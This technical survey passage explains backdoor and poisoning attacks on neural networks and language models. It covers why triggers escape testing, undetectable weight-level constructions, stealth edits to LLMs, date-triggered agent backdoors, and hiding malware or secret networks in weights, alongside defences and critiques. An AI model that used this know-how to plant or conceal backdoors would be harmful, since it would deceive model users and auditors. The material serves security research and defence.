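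Noise also gives the third weight a gradient. Suppose the loss is ½(score − correct score)². On the input (3, 1, 0.01), the error is −0.5 and the gradient on w₃ is −0.5 × 0.01 = −0.005. With a learning rate of 0.001, one step moves the weight from −50 to −49.999995. On average, each step multiplies the weight by 1 − ασ², where α is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the noise, which has the same form as weight decay. After 10,000 steps, the weight is still about −49.95. If the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, the weight would shrink to about −45, but clean scores would also shift by about 5, which a tester would be much more likely to notice. Fine-tuning may therefore fail to remove a backdoor in a reasonable time even when the gradient is nonzero.

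In *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023) study how variation in clean data affects the trigger size an attacker needs when poisoning a fixed share of the training data. They count an attack as successful if, as the training data grow, the poisoned model's errors on both clean and triggered inputs shrink as fast as an honest model's errors on clean inputs. If clean data do not vary at all along some direction, a trigger of any size along it succeeds. If the data follow a bell curve in every direction, the trigger's length must grow in proportion to √(ln n), where n is the number of training examples. Going from 10,000 examples to a million therefore lengthens the trigger by only about 22%.

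The best direction for the attacker is the one in which clean data vary least. Flynn and colleagues reached the same conclusion for linear classifiers with about as many input dimensions as training examples, and also saw the pattern in ResNet-18. A larger change to the input also helps the attacker. When Wang and colleagues raised the pixel value of a corner patch in small colour photographs from 15 to 30, on a scale of 0 to 255, the attack success rate rose from 87% to 99%.

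### Triggers that turn up by chance

If the trigger is a date or the name of a software project, ordinary inputs may contain it. Suppose a share p of them do. The chance that n independent tests include none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p ≈ ln(20) / n ≈ 3/n

A tester who sees no failures in n tests can therefore be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For 10,000 tests the bound is 0.03%, so a service that handles a million requests a day could still fail 300 times daily. If the trigger appears in one input in a million, the tester needs about three million tests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

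Those figures assume a model that otherwise makes no mistakes. A classifier with 98% accuracy makes about 200 errors in 10,000 tests, and chance typically moves that number up or down by 14, so one or two extra errors caused by a trigger would go unnoticed.

The bound also covers only inputs like the ones in the test. In Pallakonda and colleagues' agents, the trigger is a future year, which appears in every request from that year on but is absent from tests run under the current date. If an attacker supplies the trigger by hand, its frequency in past traffic also doesn't predict how often it will appear later.

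A trigger that appears by chance is more useful in fine-tuning data, if its label is correct. In the three-weight model, a clean example with x₃ at 1 produces an error of −50 and, at a learning rate of 0.001, moves the third weight from −50 to −49.95. With noise of 0.01, the same change takes 10,000 steps. Even so, at that rate it would take more than 900 such examples before the trigger failed on any input.

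### Constraints that expose contamination

Manoj and Blum's positive result assumes a learner who accepts any classifier with few training errors. A stricter learner can sometimes detect the poisoning. Let γ be the largest margin that any linear classifier achieves on the clean data, and suppose the trigger moves an input by at most γ. The learner looks for a weight vector of length at most 1/γ that gives every training example a score of at least 1 on the side its label requires. Such a vector exists for the clean data, but Manoj and Blum prove that none exists for the whole training set once it contains enough clean and poisoned examples. Some error therefore always remains, which shows the learner that something is wrong.

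To fit both a clean example x, labelled +1, and a copy with the trigger η added, labelled −1, the weights w must satisfy w·x ≥ 1 and w·(x + η) ≤ −1. Subtracting the first inequality from the second gives w·η ≤ −2. Since η has length at most γ, w must have length at least 2/γ, which is twice the limit of 1/γ. In the three-weight model, the trigger has length 1, so the third weight would have to be at least 2 in size. If the clean data had a margin of 1, the length of the whole weight vector would be limited to 1.

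This defence works only if a linear classifier can perfectly separate the clean data and the learner knows the margin. The attacker can use a longer trigger, which the theorem doesn't cover. The defence also requires the training data, which someone who downloads finished weights usually doesn't have.

Manoj and Blum's other defence is *adversarial training*, in which the learner minimises the errors that the worst allowed trigger would cause. With enough data, the learner gets either a classifier that resists all the allowed triggers or an error rate high enough to justify rejecting the dataset. In their trials on handwritten digits, this worst-case training loss rose with the share of poisoned examples. However, the learner must know the set of possible triggers in advance, and the minimisation can require too much computation. Manoj and Blum also prove that, when the poisoned share is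 small enough, a method for filtering out poisoned examples can be turned into a method for learning a classifier that resists backdoors, and vice versa.

### From linear models to deep networks

The capacity theorems apply to any family of classifiers, including neural networks, but Manoj and Blum work out the capacity only for simple families. They also assume that the learner finds a classifier with the fewest possible training errors, which real training may not do. In a linear model, the trigger's contribution is added to everything else, whereas in a deep network both pass through the same later layers, which fine-tuning can change.

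Later theory by Peinemann and colleagues closes part of this gap. It extends their one-example attack to networks of any depth whose neurons replace negative sums with zero, provided the networks are wide enough and training does not move the weights too far from their random starting values. If the neurons have no constant terms, doubling the input to such a network doubles its output, so a large enough trigger can overwhelm the rest of the input. The result for deep networks is weaker than the linear one because clean outputs may change. With n examples, a general bound limits the expected error on clean data to 1/(1 − 1/n) times the expected error on the poisoned mixture, or about 1.0001 times for 10,000 examples. Peinemann and colleagues do not examine whether a filter would notice the poisoned example or the trigger, and a very large trigger could be conspicuous.

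Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, analyse a model that is only slightly more complex than a linear one:

score = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c

The squared term responds to inputs far out along the direction u, which represents a learned feature. Clean data vary in every direction here, so poisoning does change clean outputs. But if the attacker poisons a small share π of one class, clean accuracy changes only in proportion to π², which is 0.0001 when π is 1%. The larger effect, proportional to π, shifts the two classes' scores by opposite amounts, so one class's gain in accuracy cancels the other's loss.

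The learned feature also lets an attacker poison less data without strengthening the trigger as much. With a linear model, cutting the poisoned share by a factor of 100 requires a trigger 10 times stronger. With the learned feature, 3.2 times is enough if u lines up with the trigger. The squared term grows with the square of the trigger's strength, and so does the coefficient β that training gives it, so the trigger's total effect grows with the fourth power of its strength. On simulated data matched to images of handwritten 3s and 8s, poisoning 1% of one class gave a 97% attack success rate with the squared term and 15% without it, for the same trigger. Estimates from linear models may therefore understate the risk. The analysis assumes that u points in the best direction for the attacker. When Seddik and Seddik trained u by gradient descent as well, its overlap with the trigger was between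 60% and 95% of the maximum.

For attackers who edit finished weights, Tyukin, Higham and colleagues (2021), in *The Feasibility and Inevitability of Stealth Attacks*, study deep networks directly. The attacker adds or rewrites one neuron so that it activates only when the network's internal representation of an input is close to that of the trigger. The buyer has a secret set of up to M test examples. An earlier guarantee that none of them would activate the neuron went no higher than

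1 − M/2ⁿ

where n is the number of dimensions in the representation. With 10,000 examples and 30 dimensions, that leaves a chance of about one in 100,000 that the test catches the edit. Tyukin and colleagues prove that the attacker can bring this chance as close to zero as desired, for any fixed n. They assume that the attacker can find an input whose representation falls almost exactly on a chosen point, which may be difficult in practice.

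Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Stealth edits to large language models*, apply the same idea to a single prompt that the attacker chooses. Their guarantee depends on the *intrinsic dimension* of the model's internal representations, a measure of how widely they spread out. The higher it is, the less likely a given test prompt is to set off the edit by accident. Because the attacker can randomise the trigger, the guarantee applies to any test prompt that the buyer fixed without knowing the trigger. Neither guarantee covers later fine-tuning by the buyer.

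## Proofs that inspecting the weights can also fail

In the three-weight model, anyone who read the file would notice −50 beside 2 and −1. A real network has millions of weights of many sizes, and an attacker can spread a change across thousands of them. Cryptographers have proved that, for some kinds of network, no test that runs in a reasonable time would reliably find the backdoor, even if the tester had every weight. It is much less clear that these proofs cover the networks people download.

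### The undetectability game

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, gave the first precise definitions of an undetectable backdoor. Later work states the white-box version as a game. A referee flips a fair coin to decide whether to produce an honest model or a backdoored one, then gives the tester the complete file. The tester knows how the attack works but not the attacker's secret random choices, and has to guess which kind of model it is. The tester's distinguishing advantage is

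advantage = |2 × P(correct guess) − 1|

A tester who guesses at random is right half the time and has an advantage of 0, while one who is right 75% of the time has an advantage of 0.5. The advantage also equals the share of backdoored models that the tester flags minus the share of honest models they flag by mistake.

The referee needs a recipe for training honest models. Training involves random choices, such as the starting weights, so the same recipe can produce many different files. The tester sees one file and has to decide whether it came from the honest recipe or the attacker's. A proof of undetectability therefore depends on which recipe counts as honest.

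A backdoor is *statistically* undetectable if every tester has an advantage close to zero, however long they compute. The best possible advantage equals the *total variation distance* between the two populations:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(f) − Q(f)|

P(f) and Q(f) are the probabilities of file f under the honest recipe and under the attack, and the sum is over all possible files. Suppose the only difference is that one bit equals 1 in 50% of honest files and 60% of backdoored ones. The distance is then ½(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, and a tester who flags every file where that bit is 1 achieves exactly that advantage.

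*Computational* undetectability rules out detection only by testers whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. An exhaustive search might still find the backdoor, but it could take longer than the age of the universe. Such proofs assume that some well-studied mathematical problem has no fast solution.

### The 2022 constructions

In Goldwasser and colleagues' example, a bank hires a contractor to train a model that approves loans. The contractor keeps a secret key, which it can use to guarantee approval of any application by slightly changing some of the digits. It sells customers a service that tells them which digits to change.

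One of their constructions can add such a backdoor to any classifier. It uses digital signatures, which only the owner of a private key can produce but anyone can check against a message. The backdoored model treats part of each input as a message and part as a signature, and changes its answer if the two match. A tester who can only run the model has no feasible way to find even one input on which it differs from the original. Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help the tester make new ones.

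This protects the backdoor only from testers who can't see the weights. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that the part of the network that checks signatures is easy to find by inspection.

For white-box undetectability, Goldwasser and colleagues turned to networks with one hidden layer whose weights are random and stay fixed. The contractor trains such a network on the agreed data with the agreed algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers. In an honest network, each hidden neuron has a weight vector g whose d entries are independent draws from a bell curve with variance 1. In the backdoored network, the weights vary more along one secret direction ν:

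honest: g ~ N(0, I)

backdoored: g ~ N(0, I + θννᵀ)

N(0, ·) is a bell-curve distribution centred on zero, I means variance 1 in every direction, and θ is the extra variance along ν. Only a few entries of ν are nonzero. The attacker triggers the backdoor by adding a small multiple of ν to the input.

The trigger works because each neuron replaces negative sums with zero. For an input x, a neuron's average output is

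√( (|x|² + θ(ν·x)²) / 2π )

For an input of length 1 at right angles to ν, with θ = 4, adding 0.5ν raises the average output by 50% in the backdoored network and by only 12% in the honest one. The network chooses a class by comparing its neurons' activity with a threshold, so the larger rise can change which class it chooses. Ordinary inputs have little component along ν, so the extra variance has almost no effect on them.

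*Principal component analysis* (PCA), which finds the direction in which the weight vectors vary most, can miss a weak planted direction. With few neurons and many input dimensions, the weights vary a lot along some directions by chance, so the planted one doesn't stand out. A tester who knew that only k entries of ν are nonzero could try every set of k positions, but with 512 dimensions and k = 22, there are about 10³⁸ sets.

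Deciding whether a hidden direction of this kind exists is the *sparse PCA* problem. Researchers believe it has no fast solution when k is at most about √d and θ is far smaller than

k √(ln d / t)

where t is the number of weight vectors. They base this on another problem that has resisted fast solution, finding a planted group of mutual acquaintances in a large random social network. A second white-box construction, for networks that use waves as features, relies instead on problems about lattices, which also underlie encryption designed to resist quantum computers.

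These results also limit attempts to certify that a model resists small malicious changes to its inputs. If a training method always produced resistant models, an undetectable backdoor for that method would produce a model that fails on a slightly altered version of every input, yet no efficient test could distinguish it from a resistant one.

### Sparse Backdoor

The 2022 white-box proofs don't cover trained multi-layer networks. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) try to extend the proofs to ordinary image classifiers with an attack called Sparse Backdoor. The attack leaves most of the network unchanged and edits the last layer or layers, which turn a list of features into a score for each class.

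Let wⱼ be the weights that lead to neuron j in one of these layers. The attack replaces them with

w̃ⱼ = wⱼ + ηⱼ + ξⱼs

Here s is a secret direction of length 1 with few nonzero entries. The coefficient ξⱼ is a random number with variance σ², and ηⱼ is random noise with variance τ² in each weight. Before editing any weights, the attacker searches for a trigger, a faint change to the pixels of at most 24 on a scale of 0 to 255, that strongly shifts the network's features. The attacker derives s for the first edited layer from that shift. Adding the trigger to an image moves its features by β along s. In the final layer, this changes the score of class j by about βξⱼ. The attacker gives the largest coefficient to the target class. If β is 2 and the coefficients for three classes are 3, 0 and −1, the scores change by 6, 0 and −2.

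The noise does nothing for the attack itself. Its purpose is to define a population of honest models, because one pre-trained file doesn't come with a known distribution. Choudhary and colleagues take the original network with only the noise added as their clean reference:

w′ⱼ = wⱼ + ηⱼ

Suppose the tester knows even the original weights wⱼ. Subtracting wⱼ and dividing by τ leaves samples from N(0, I) for the reference model and from N(0, I + θssᵀ) for the backdoored model, with θ = σ²/τ². Telling these apart is the sparse PCA problem. The proof is by reduction. Anyone with a fast test for the backdoor could solve any sparse PCA problem with samples yⱼ by writing wⱼ + τyⱼ into the network and using the test's result as the answer. So if sparse PCA has no fast solution, no such test exists.

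In networks with several of these final layers, the neurons with the largest positive coefficients in one layer define the secret direction for the next. The proof compares versions of the network that differ in a single layer and adds up the advantages, so the bound holds for any fixed number of layers.

### Detectors and clean accuracy

Choudhary and colleagues tested the attack on three networks and three sets of images: small photographs (CIFAR-10), house numbers (SVHN) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The table gives averages over ten runs, in per cent.

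| Images | Network | Original accuracy | Noised reference | Backdoored | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 80.2 | 80.0 | 74.1 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8 | 86.8 | 78.3 | 93.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Vision Transformer | 97.5 | 97.5 | 97.3 | 99.6 |
| SVHN | ConvNet | 91.1 | 90.9 | 85.2 | 75.5 |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 94.3 | 94.3 | 85.2 | 80.4 |
| SVHN | Vision Transformer | 96.9 | 96.9 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
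| GTSRB | ConvNet | 88.7 | 88.6 | 80.8 | 75.0 |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 94.4 | 94.4 | 87.4 | 60.8 |
| GTSRB | Vision Transformer | 98.0 | 98.0 | 97.6 | 70.8 |

Part of the success rate comes from the trigger alone, which sent 28.6% of images to the target class even on the untouched ConvNet for house numbers. Fine-tuning on clean images weakened the backdoor in some of the nine cases but barely weakened it in others.

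Three published detectors then examined ten backdoored models and ten noised references for each row of the table. All three try to reconstruct a trigger: Neural Cleanse in the pixels, FeatureRE in the network's internal features, and UNICORN in both. Their mean advantages were 0.14, 0.01 and 0.21, and the overall mean was 0.12.

Those figures slightly overstate the detectors' performance, because Choudhary and colleagues ignore the sign of each difference. With only ten models of each kind in each row, chance alone produces differences of this size. Across all nine rows, Neural Cleanse flagged 30 of the 90 backdoored models and 31 of the 90 reference models. FeatureRE flagged 29 and 28, mostly by flagging either every model in a given row or none. Only UNICORN did somewhat better than chance, flagging 28 and 15.

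A more basic dispute is whether the reference population counts as clean. Choudhary and colleagues argue that a sound detector must give the same verdict to any two models that give the same answers. The noised reference matched the original's answers on between 97% and nearly 100% of test images, so they count it as clean, and any detector that flags the backdoored model must then flag some clean models too. Eggen and colleagues reply that a trained network with noise added is no longer a naturally occurring model. This matters in practice because honest publishers have no obvious reason to add random noise to a finished classifier, so a repository could reject every model that seems to contain it. That rule would have zero advantage in the game but would still stop the attack. The proof doesn't establish whether a tester could detect the noise without the original weights, but comparing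 the file with those weights would reveal that it had been changed.

Clean accuracy is a bigger problem, because the tester in the game may run ordinary images through the model. Noise alone never lowered accuracy by more than 0.24 points on average, while the full attack lowered it by between 5.9 and 9.1 points on ConvNet and ResNet-18. A tester who knew what accuracy to expect could often win just by measuring it. This would work much less well on the Vision Transformers, where accuracy fell by 1.4 points or less.

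The fast, successful test doesn't contradict the theorem, because the experiments don't meet its conditions. For ResNet-18, d is 512 and k is 22, and for two of the datasets the attack changes ten columns of weights, one for each class. The theorem then applies only when θ is far below 22 × √(ln 512 / 10), which is about 17. By Choudhary and colleagues' figures, θ was between 419 and 1,164 times k, or roughly 9,200 to 25,600. At the lower of these values, about 95% of the squared change to the weights lies along the single direction s, and about 5% is noise. A tester who has the original weights, as the proof allows, could find s by ordinary PCA.

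Choudhary and colleagues defend their settings on the grounds that θ/k did not grow systematically with layer width, which is compatible with a condition about ever wider layers. But the logarithm in that condition grows extremely slowly. With ten classes, and ignoring constants that the theory leaves open, the threshold would reach 419k only in a layer whose width has more than 760,000 digits. Even for an attack that met the condition, the theorem establishes only that the advantage tends to zero as layers widen, and gives no figure for a width of 512.

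The experiments also used a version of s that is sparse only after a rotation computed from the trigger. Choudhary and colleagues argue that a defender couldn't predict the direction because different runs of the trigger search end in different places, but the sparse PCA assumption doesn't guarantee that the direction is unpredictable. The detector results are therefore evidence about three particular detectors, and the theorem describes a weaker signal than the one in these models.

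### Inputs that collide

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (July 2026), by Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, starts from a training method that already uses random weights, so it doesn't need an artificial reference. The first layer is a matrix A that compresses n input numbers into m. Its entries are independent draws from a bell curve, and training never changes them. The later layers can learn freely as long as they don't magnify small differences or shrink large ones too much. Inputs must be whole numbers within a fixed range, like pixel values.

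The attacker picks a secret list z of n entries, each +1 or −1, and draws the rows of A so that each row's weighted sum with z is almost zero. The rest of training goes ahead as usual. For any input x, the attacker can then produce a partner x + z with

A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax

Suppose a row is (0.8, −0.3, −0.5) and z is (1, 1, 1). The input (3, 1, 2) gives 2.4 − 0.3 − 1.0 = 1.1. Adding z makes the input (4, 2, 3), which gives 3.2 − 0.6 − 1.5 = 1.1 as well. The later layers receive nearly the same numbers for both inputs, so their outputs are nearly the same. This backdoor could help an attacker create false matches between different inputs. The same secret could also let the model's maker prove who trained it.

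Every entry of A affects ordinary outputs, so none of these weights are idle. The backdoor is a relation among all the entries in a row, so removing dormant neurons would not target it. A great many random matrices would work equally well, and the attacker chooses one whose secret they know. The white-box attacks of 2022 exploit the same freedom of choice.

The total variation distance between honest and backdoored models is at most of order √(m/n), apart from a logarithmic factor. There is also a simple test that comes close to this limit. In an honest matrix, the squares of all mn entries add up to mn on average, with a standard deviation of √(2mn). Forcing each row to cancel along z removes about 1 from its sum of squares, or m altogether. The shift, in standard deviations, is

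m / √(2mn) = √(m / 2n)

The paper's demonstration used small pictures of clothing and compressed their 784 pixels to 256 numbers. Without the backdoor, the sum would average 200,704 with a standard deviation of about 634. The backdoor lowers it by about 256, which gives a tester an advantage of roughly 0.16, small but well above zero. Compressing a million inputs to 100 numbers would reduce that advantage to about 0.003.

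Stronger compression also makes the backdoor more powerful. The theorem compares how close the key brings two outputs with how close an efficient search can bring them without it. Under standard assumptions about lattice problems, the key is better by a factor of at least about

2^(n/m) / (β√(nm))

where β measures how unevenly the later layers stretch distances. With 10,000 inputs compressed to 100 numbers, this is about 10²⁷ divided by β. With the demonstration's 784 and 256, it is about 0.02 even when β is 1, so the theorem promises no advantage at that size.

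An attacker can get a stronger backdoor in a small network by making the rows cancel more exactly. In a trial on single layers with 100 inputs and 30 outputs, the secret list gave an output of length 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the shortest output found by any of three search methods had length 0.13. The statistical proof does not cover cancellation this exact. The paper suggests that efficient tests might still fail, but leaves the question open.

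The paper also criticises the 2022 constructions because Goldwasser and colleagues did not compare the power of their key with what an attacker could do without it. Small, carefully chosen changes to the input can already change many classifiers' answers, so a backdoor is worth planting only if the key does better than that. In the wave-based construction, an efficient attacker without the key can find stronger adversarial examples than the key produces. This weakens the case for the construction as an attack, but the proof that nobody can detect it is still valid.

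### Learned directions and obfuscated networks

Eggen and colleagues use a direction the network has already learned. They add an extra layer just before the output, train the network, and find the direction that best separates the internal states of two classes, such as ships and trucks. They keep only the largest entries of that direction, stretch the extra layer's weights along it, and merge the layer into the output layer, which restores the network's original shape. An optimised change to an image of one class then pushes it along the stretched direction into the other class.

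On ResNet-18 and a Vision Transformer, with four sets of images, the attack succeeded on 85–100% of triggered inputs, but untampered networks already misclassified many of the same inputs. For cars relabelled as trucks, the rate was 91% without the backdoor and 95% with it. Clean accuracy fell by between zero and nine points. Neural Cleanse did not identify the target class in any of the 16 cases.

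Nobody has proved that this construction is undetectable. A tester who knows the method could estimate the direction, since it comes from the boundary between two classes and isn't random. Eggen and colleagues conjecture that a test using this estimate would still fail in practice because trained weights naturally vary more along some directions than others. A proof would require a mathematical description of how trained weights are distributed, and none exists. The conjecture also assumes that the tester can't train clean networks for comparison.

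Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, show how to hide backdoors in much more general networks. They convert a network into a circuit of logical operations, add a cryptographic backdoor, and scramble the circuit with *indistinguishability obfuscation* before converting it back into a network. After this scrambling, no efficient test can tell apart two circuits of the same size that compute the same function. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* points out that the method is far too inefficient for practical use, and that the honest models in the comparison must contain scrambled circuits too. A buyer who expected an ordinary network would have good reason to reject a scrambled one.

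### Defences that don't need detection

These proofs assume an attacker who controls the random numbers used in training or can edit the weights. They don't show that someone who only poisons data can hide a backdoor this way, and Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that known statistical tests would expose such an attempt. The proofs cover only inspection of the weights, so a defender can still examine inputs for triggers and monitor what the model does.

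When the attack depends on tampered random numbers, the buyer can supply the random numbers instead. In the design with a frozen first layer, a buyer could generate that layer and check that the returned file still contains it. More generally, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a contractor could prove cryptographically that it ran the agreed training with properly chosen random numbers. Producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training. The proof also helps only buyers who have specified the training method, and many buyers hire a contractor because they don't know how to train a model.

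The buyer can also add random noise to each input and combine the model's answers on several noisy copies. This can disrupt a faint trigger, but the buyer must know roughly how large the trigger can be. An attacker who expects the noise can use a larger trigger, and the noise needed to disrupt it might make the model useless on ordinary inputs. The buyer could instead train the model further, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the signature-based backdoor can survive this. They leave open whether their white-box backdoors can too.

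Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, show that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. The idea comes from work in the 1980s on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program P adds and subtracts numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, choose a random number u and use the program three times:

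P( P(x, +, u), +, P(y, −, u) )

The u cancels, so the result is correct if all three calls are. Each call fails about 15% of the time, so one round fails at most about 45% of the time. Repeating the calculation with new values of u and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

The same approach can work for a model if the true answers follow a suitable rule. For example, if the correct answer g(x) is a linear function of the input, then g(x) = g(x + u) − g(u), and the defender can query the model at other points instead of at x. Goldwasser and colleagues choose these points so that each one, taken alone, looks like a random ordinary input. An accurate model answers most of these queries correctly, so corrupting its outputs at or near x gains an attacker little. Adding noise to the input does not give this protection because all the noisy copies stay close to x.

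The defender needs only to run the model, and the proofs hold for any backdoor, including undetectable ones. But they require the true answers to be close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a function of yes-or-no inputs with a simple enough structure, such as a shallow decision tree. Researchers don't know of a comparable rule for the labels of photographs or the next word in a text. For functions of yes-or-no inputs, the method produces a complete clean model. For linear functions and polynomials, it corrects one answer at a time, which takes less computation. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that no secure method of this kind can work for every distribution of data.

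## Experiments that store files or a second network in the weights

Unlike a backdoor, a stored file or hidden second network doesn't have to change any of the model's outputs, because someone later reads it directly from the weights. It can therefore be hidden in places that are useless for a backdoor, such as the low-order bits of the weights or the order of the neurons.

### Training data hidden by the training code

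Song and colleagues studied a malicious supplier of training code who has no direct access to the customer's data, and tried four ways to hide that data in the finished model. The simplest overwrites the low-order bits of the weights with compressed data after training. Their text classifier had 2.6 million 32-bit weights and could spare 22 bits of each, enough to store about 7 megabytes. An image classifier with 460,000 weights could spare 18 bits per weight, with a loss of 0.14 percentage points of accuracy. The attacker recovered the hidden data from both models without errors.

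Two other methods work during training by adding a term to the loss that resembles an ordinary penalty on large weights. One pushes the sign of each weight to match one bit of the secret data. A classifier that sorted faces by gender stored 25 training photographs this way with no loss of accuracy and an average pixel error of 0.15 on a scale of 0 to 255. The other method makes the weights rise and fall with pixel brightness. It holds about eight times as many pictures but reproduces them less exactly. A classifier for ten classes of small photographs stored 455 pictures this way, with an average pixel error of 30 and a drop of 1.8 percentage points in accuracy.

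The sign results are more surprising than the low-order-bit results because flipping a sign can change a weight a lot, while changing a low-order bit barely affects it. These networks still worked with most of their signs determined by unrelated data. There is room for the secret because many different settings of the weights do the public task about equally well, not because some weights are idle. The attacker steers training towards a setting that also encodes the secret.

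The fourth method needs no access to the weights. The code adds made-up inputs to the training set, with labels that encode the secret data, and the attacker later sends the same inputs to the model and reads the data from its answers. The gender classifier learned 170,000 such inputs alongside 57,000 real photographs. The attack recovered 17 recognisable faces, one bit per query, and reduced the classifier's accuracy by half a percentage point. In a separate trial, smaller networks memorised much less than larger ones, although their accuracy on ordinary photographs was similar.

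### Malware files and the price of robustness

In *EvilModel*, Wang and colleagues overwrote whole weights with pieces of malware, encoded so that each weight stayed within its usual range. They targeted neurons in the last layer before the output of an AlexNet image classifier trained to sort pictures of clothing. Replacing a quarter of the layer's 4,096 neurons lowered accuracy from 93.75% to 93.63%, and replacing half lowered it to 93.11%. Replacing all of them reduced the network to guessing. The 36.9 megabytes reported earlier took up about 77% of the layer, and the other layers had to be trained further to make up for the lost accuracy. Without that training, the layer could hold 26.8 megabytes before accuracy fell by more than one percentage point.

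The number of neurons that could be replaced depended heavily on the layer. Accuracy fell by a full point after 2,285 replacements in the roomier layer, but after only 55 in the layer just before it. Small networks had little spare capacity in any layer. The accuracy of MobileNet, a 13.6-megabyte classifier for phones, fell from 71.9% to 68.5% with a 1.7-megabyte file and to 39.7% with a 3.4-megabyte one. VGG19, at 548 megabytes, carried 12.8 megabytes with no measurable loss.

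Such a file is fragile, because a program with even a few wrong bits may not run. Wang and colleagues expect fine-tuning, pruning or compression to break it, though they didn't measure this. *MaleficNet* (2022) introduced a more robust method, which Hitaj, Pagnotta and colleagues extended in *Do You Trust Your Model?* (2024). The method is based on a military radio technique that spreads a faint signal so widely that it passes for noise.

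Each bit of the file becomes a pattern of tiny increases and decreases across many weights. A reader who knows the pattern adds up those weights with matching signs. The tiny changes accumulate, while the original weights, which have nothing to do with the pattern, mostly cancel out. If the pattern covers n weights and shifts each by δ, and the weights themselves have a standard deviation of σ, then

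signal-to-noise ratio ≈ δ√n / σ

With 10,000 weights and shifts of σ/20, the ratio is 5. Halving the shifts would require four times as many weights to keep the same ratio. Damage to a few weights hardly changes the total, so the file can survive changes to the model. Different bits can share the same weights if their patterns differ, but each extra bit disturbs the network a little more.

An *error-correcting code* then repairs bits that still come out wrong. A simple one adds three check bits to every four bits of the message and can correct one error among the seven. MaleficNet uses a more efficient code, but the check bits in any such code leave less room for the file.

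Hiding a file in a network's weights can lower its accuracy. EvilModel's method put 12.8 megabytes into ResNet101, a larger relative of ResNet50, and lowered its accuracy from 77.4% to 74.5%. MaleficNet lowered it from 77.0% to 74.5% with a file less than a twentieth of the size (0.59 megabytes). The largest file in Hitaj and colleagues' tests, at 1.88 megabytes, lowered the accuracy of VGG16 (134 million weights) by about 1.7 points. A DenseNet with 7 million weights lost almost ten points with a file of 0.08 megabytes.

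Hitaj and colleagues report that the hidden file survives fine-tuning and pruning. An attacker can fine-tune the model after hiding the file to recover some of the lost accuracy. None of 32 antivirus engines flagged the altered models, although 62% to 92% of them detected the same malware when it was stored as an ordinary file.

### A stored file needs a reader

The antivirus results show only that scanners miss the file while it is spread through the weights. The file does nothing until a program on the victim's machine extracts and runs it, and the EvilModel experiments assume that such a program is already there. Hitaj and colleagues instead hid this program in the model file, where it ran as soon as the victim loaded the model with PyTorch, a software library. They treat evading security software after the malware starts running as a separate problem, so their demonstration doesn't show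 that the whole attack would work on a well-defended machine.

PyTorch changed its default settings in January 2025 to stop code from running in this way, though users can still override them. For cases where the attacker can't put code into the file, such as federated learning, Hitaj and colleagues suggest using a harmless-looking companion app to read the hidden data, but they did not build one.

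### A second network under a secret key

Guo and colleagues, whose industrial spy smuggles out a proprietary model inside a public one, used the whole network for both tasks. Let h be the network in its normal order and h_π the same weights after the key's permutation π has shuffled them within each layer. Training minimises

L = average of ℓ(h(x), y) over public examples + average of ℓ(h_π(x′), y′) over secret examples

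where ℓ is the loss on one example. Suppose a layer has the weights (0.5, −1, 2), and the key puts the third weight first. The secret network then has (2, 0.5, −1). For the input (1, 1, 0), the public network computes 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 and the secret one 2 + 0.5 = 2.5. Each training step works out the secret network's gradient in the shuffled order, moves it back to the normal order and adds it to the public one. Every weight therefore serves both tasks, and a defender who removed dormant neurons would not be aiming at the secret one in particular.

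Guo and colleagues trained ResNet50 on four image datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), SVHN and GTSRB. The table compares the percentage accuracy, averaged over five runs, of networks trained on one task with that of a single network that held all four tasks, each under its own key.

| Normalisation | Tasks in the network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
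| Batch | One | 94.45 | 75.14 | 97.94 | 97.61 |
| Batch | All four | 93.83 | 74.89 | 97.73 | 97.52 |
| Group | One | 93.35 | 68.22 | 97.87 | 97.83 |
| Group | All four | 90.04 | 65.81 | 96.75 | 97.11 |

With *batch normalisation*, which rescales signals inside the network using averages recorded during training, holding all four tasks lowered accuracy by at most about 0.6 points on each. But every key produces different averages, so the file has to contain a separate set for each one, and an inspector who found four sets would know something was wrong. *Group normalisation* calculates its averages afresh for each input and leaves no such trace, but with it, holding four tasks lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3.3 points. With a single hidden network, accuracy fell by no more than about 0.9 points on either task.

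### The permutation theorem and its limits

Guo and colleagues also prove that detecting a hidden network can be extremely hard. Suppose an inspector has the weights and labelled examples of the suspected secret task. Deciding whether some reordering of the weights brings the loss on those examples below a threshold L is *NP-complete*. A proposed reordering is quick to check, but a fast method that always determined whether a successful one exists would also lead to fast methods for thousands of other problems that have no known fast method.

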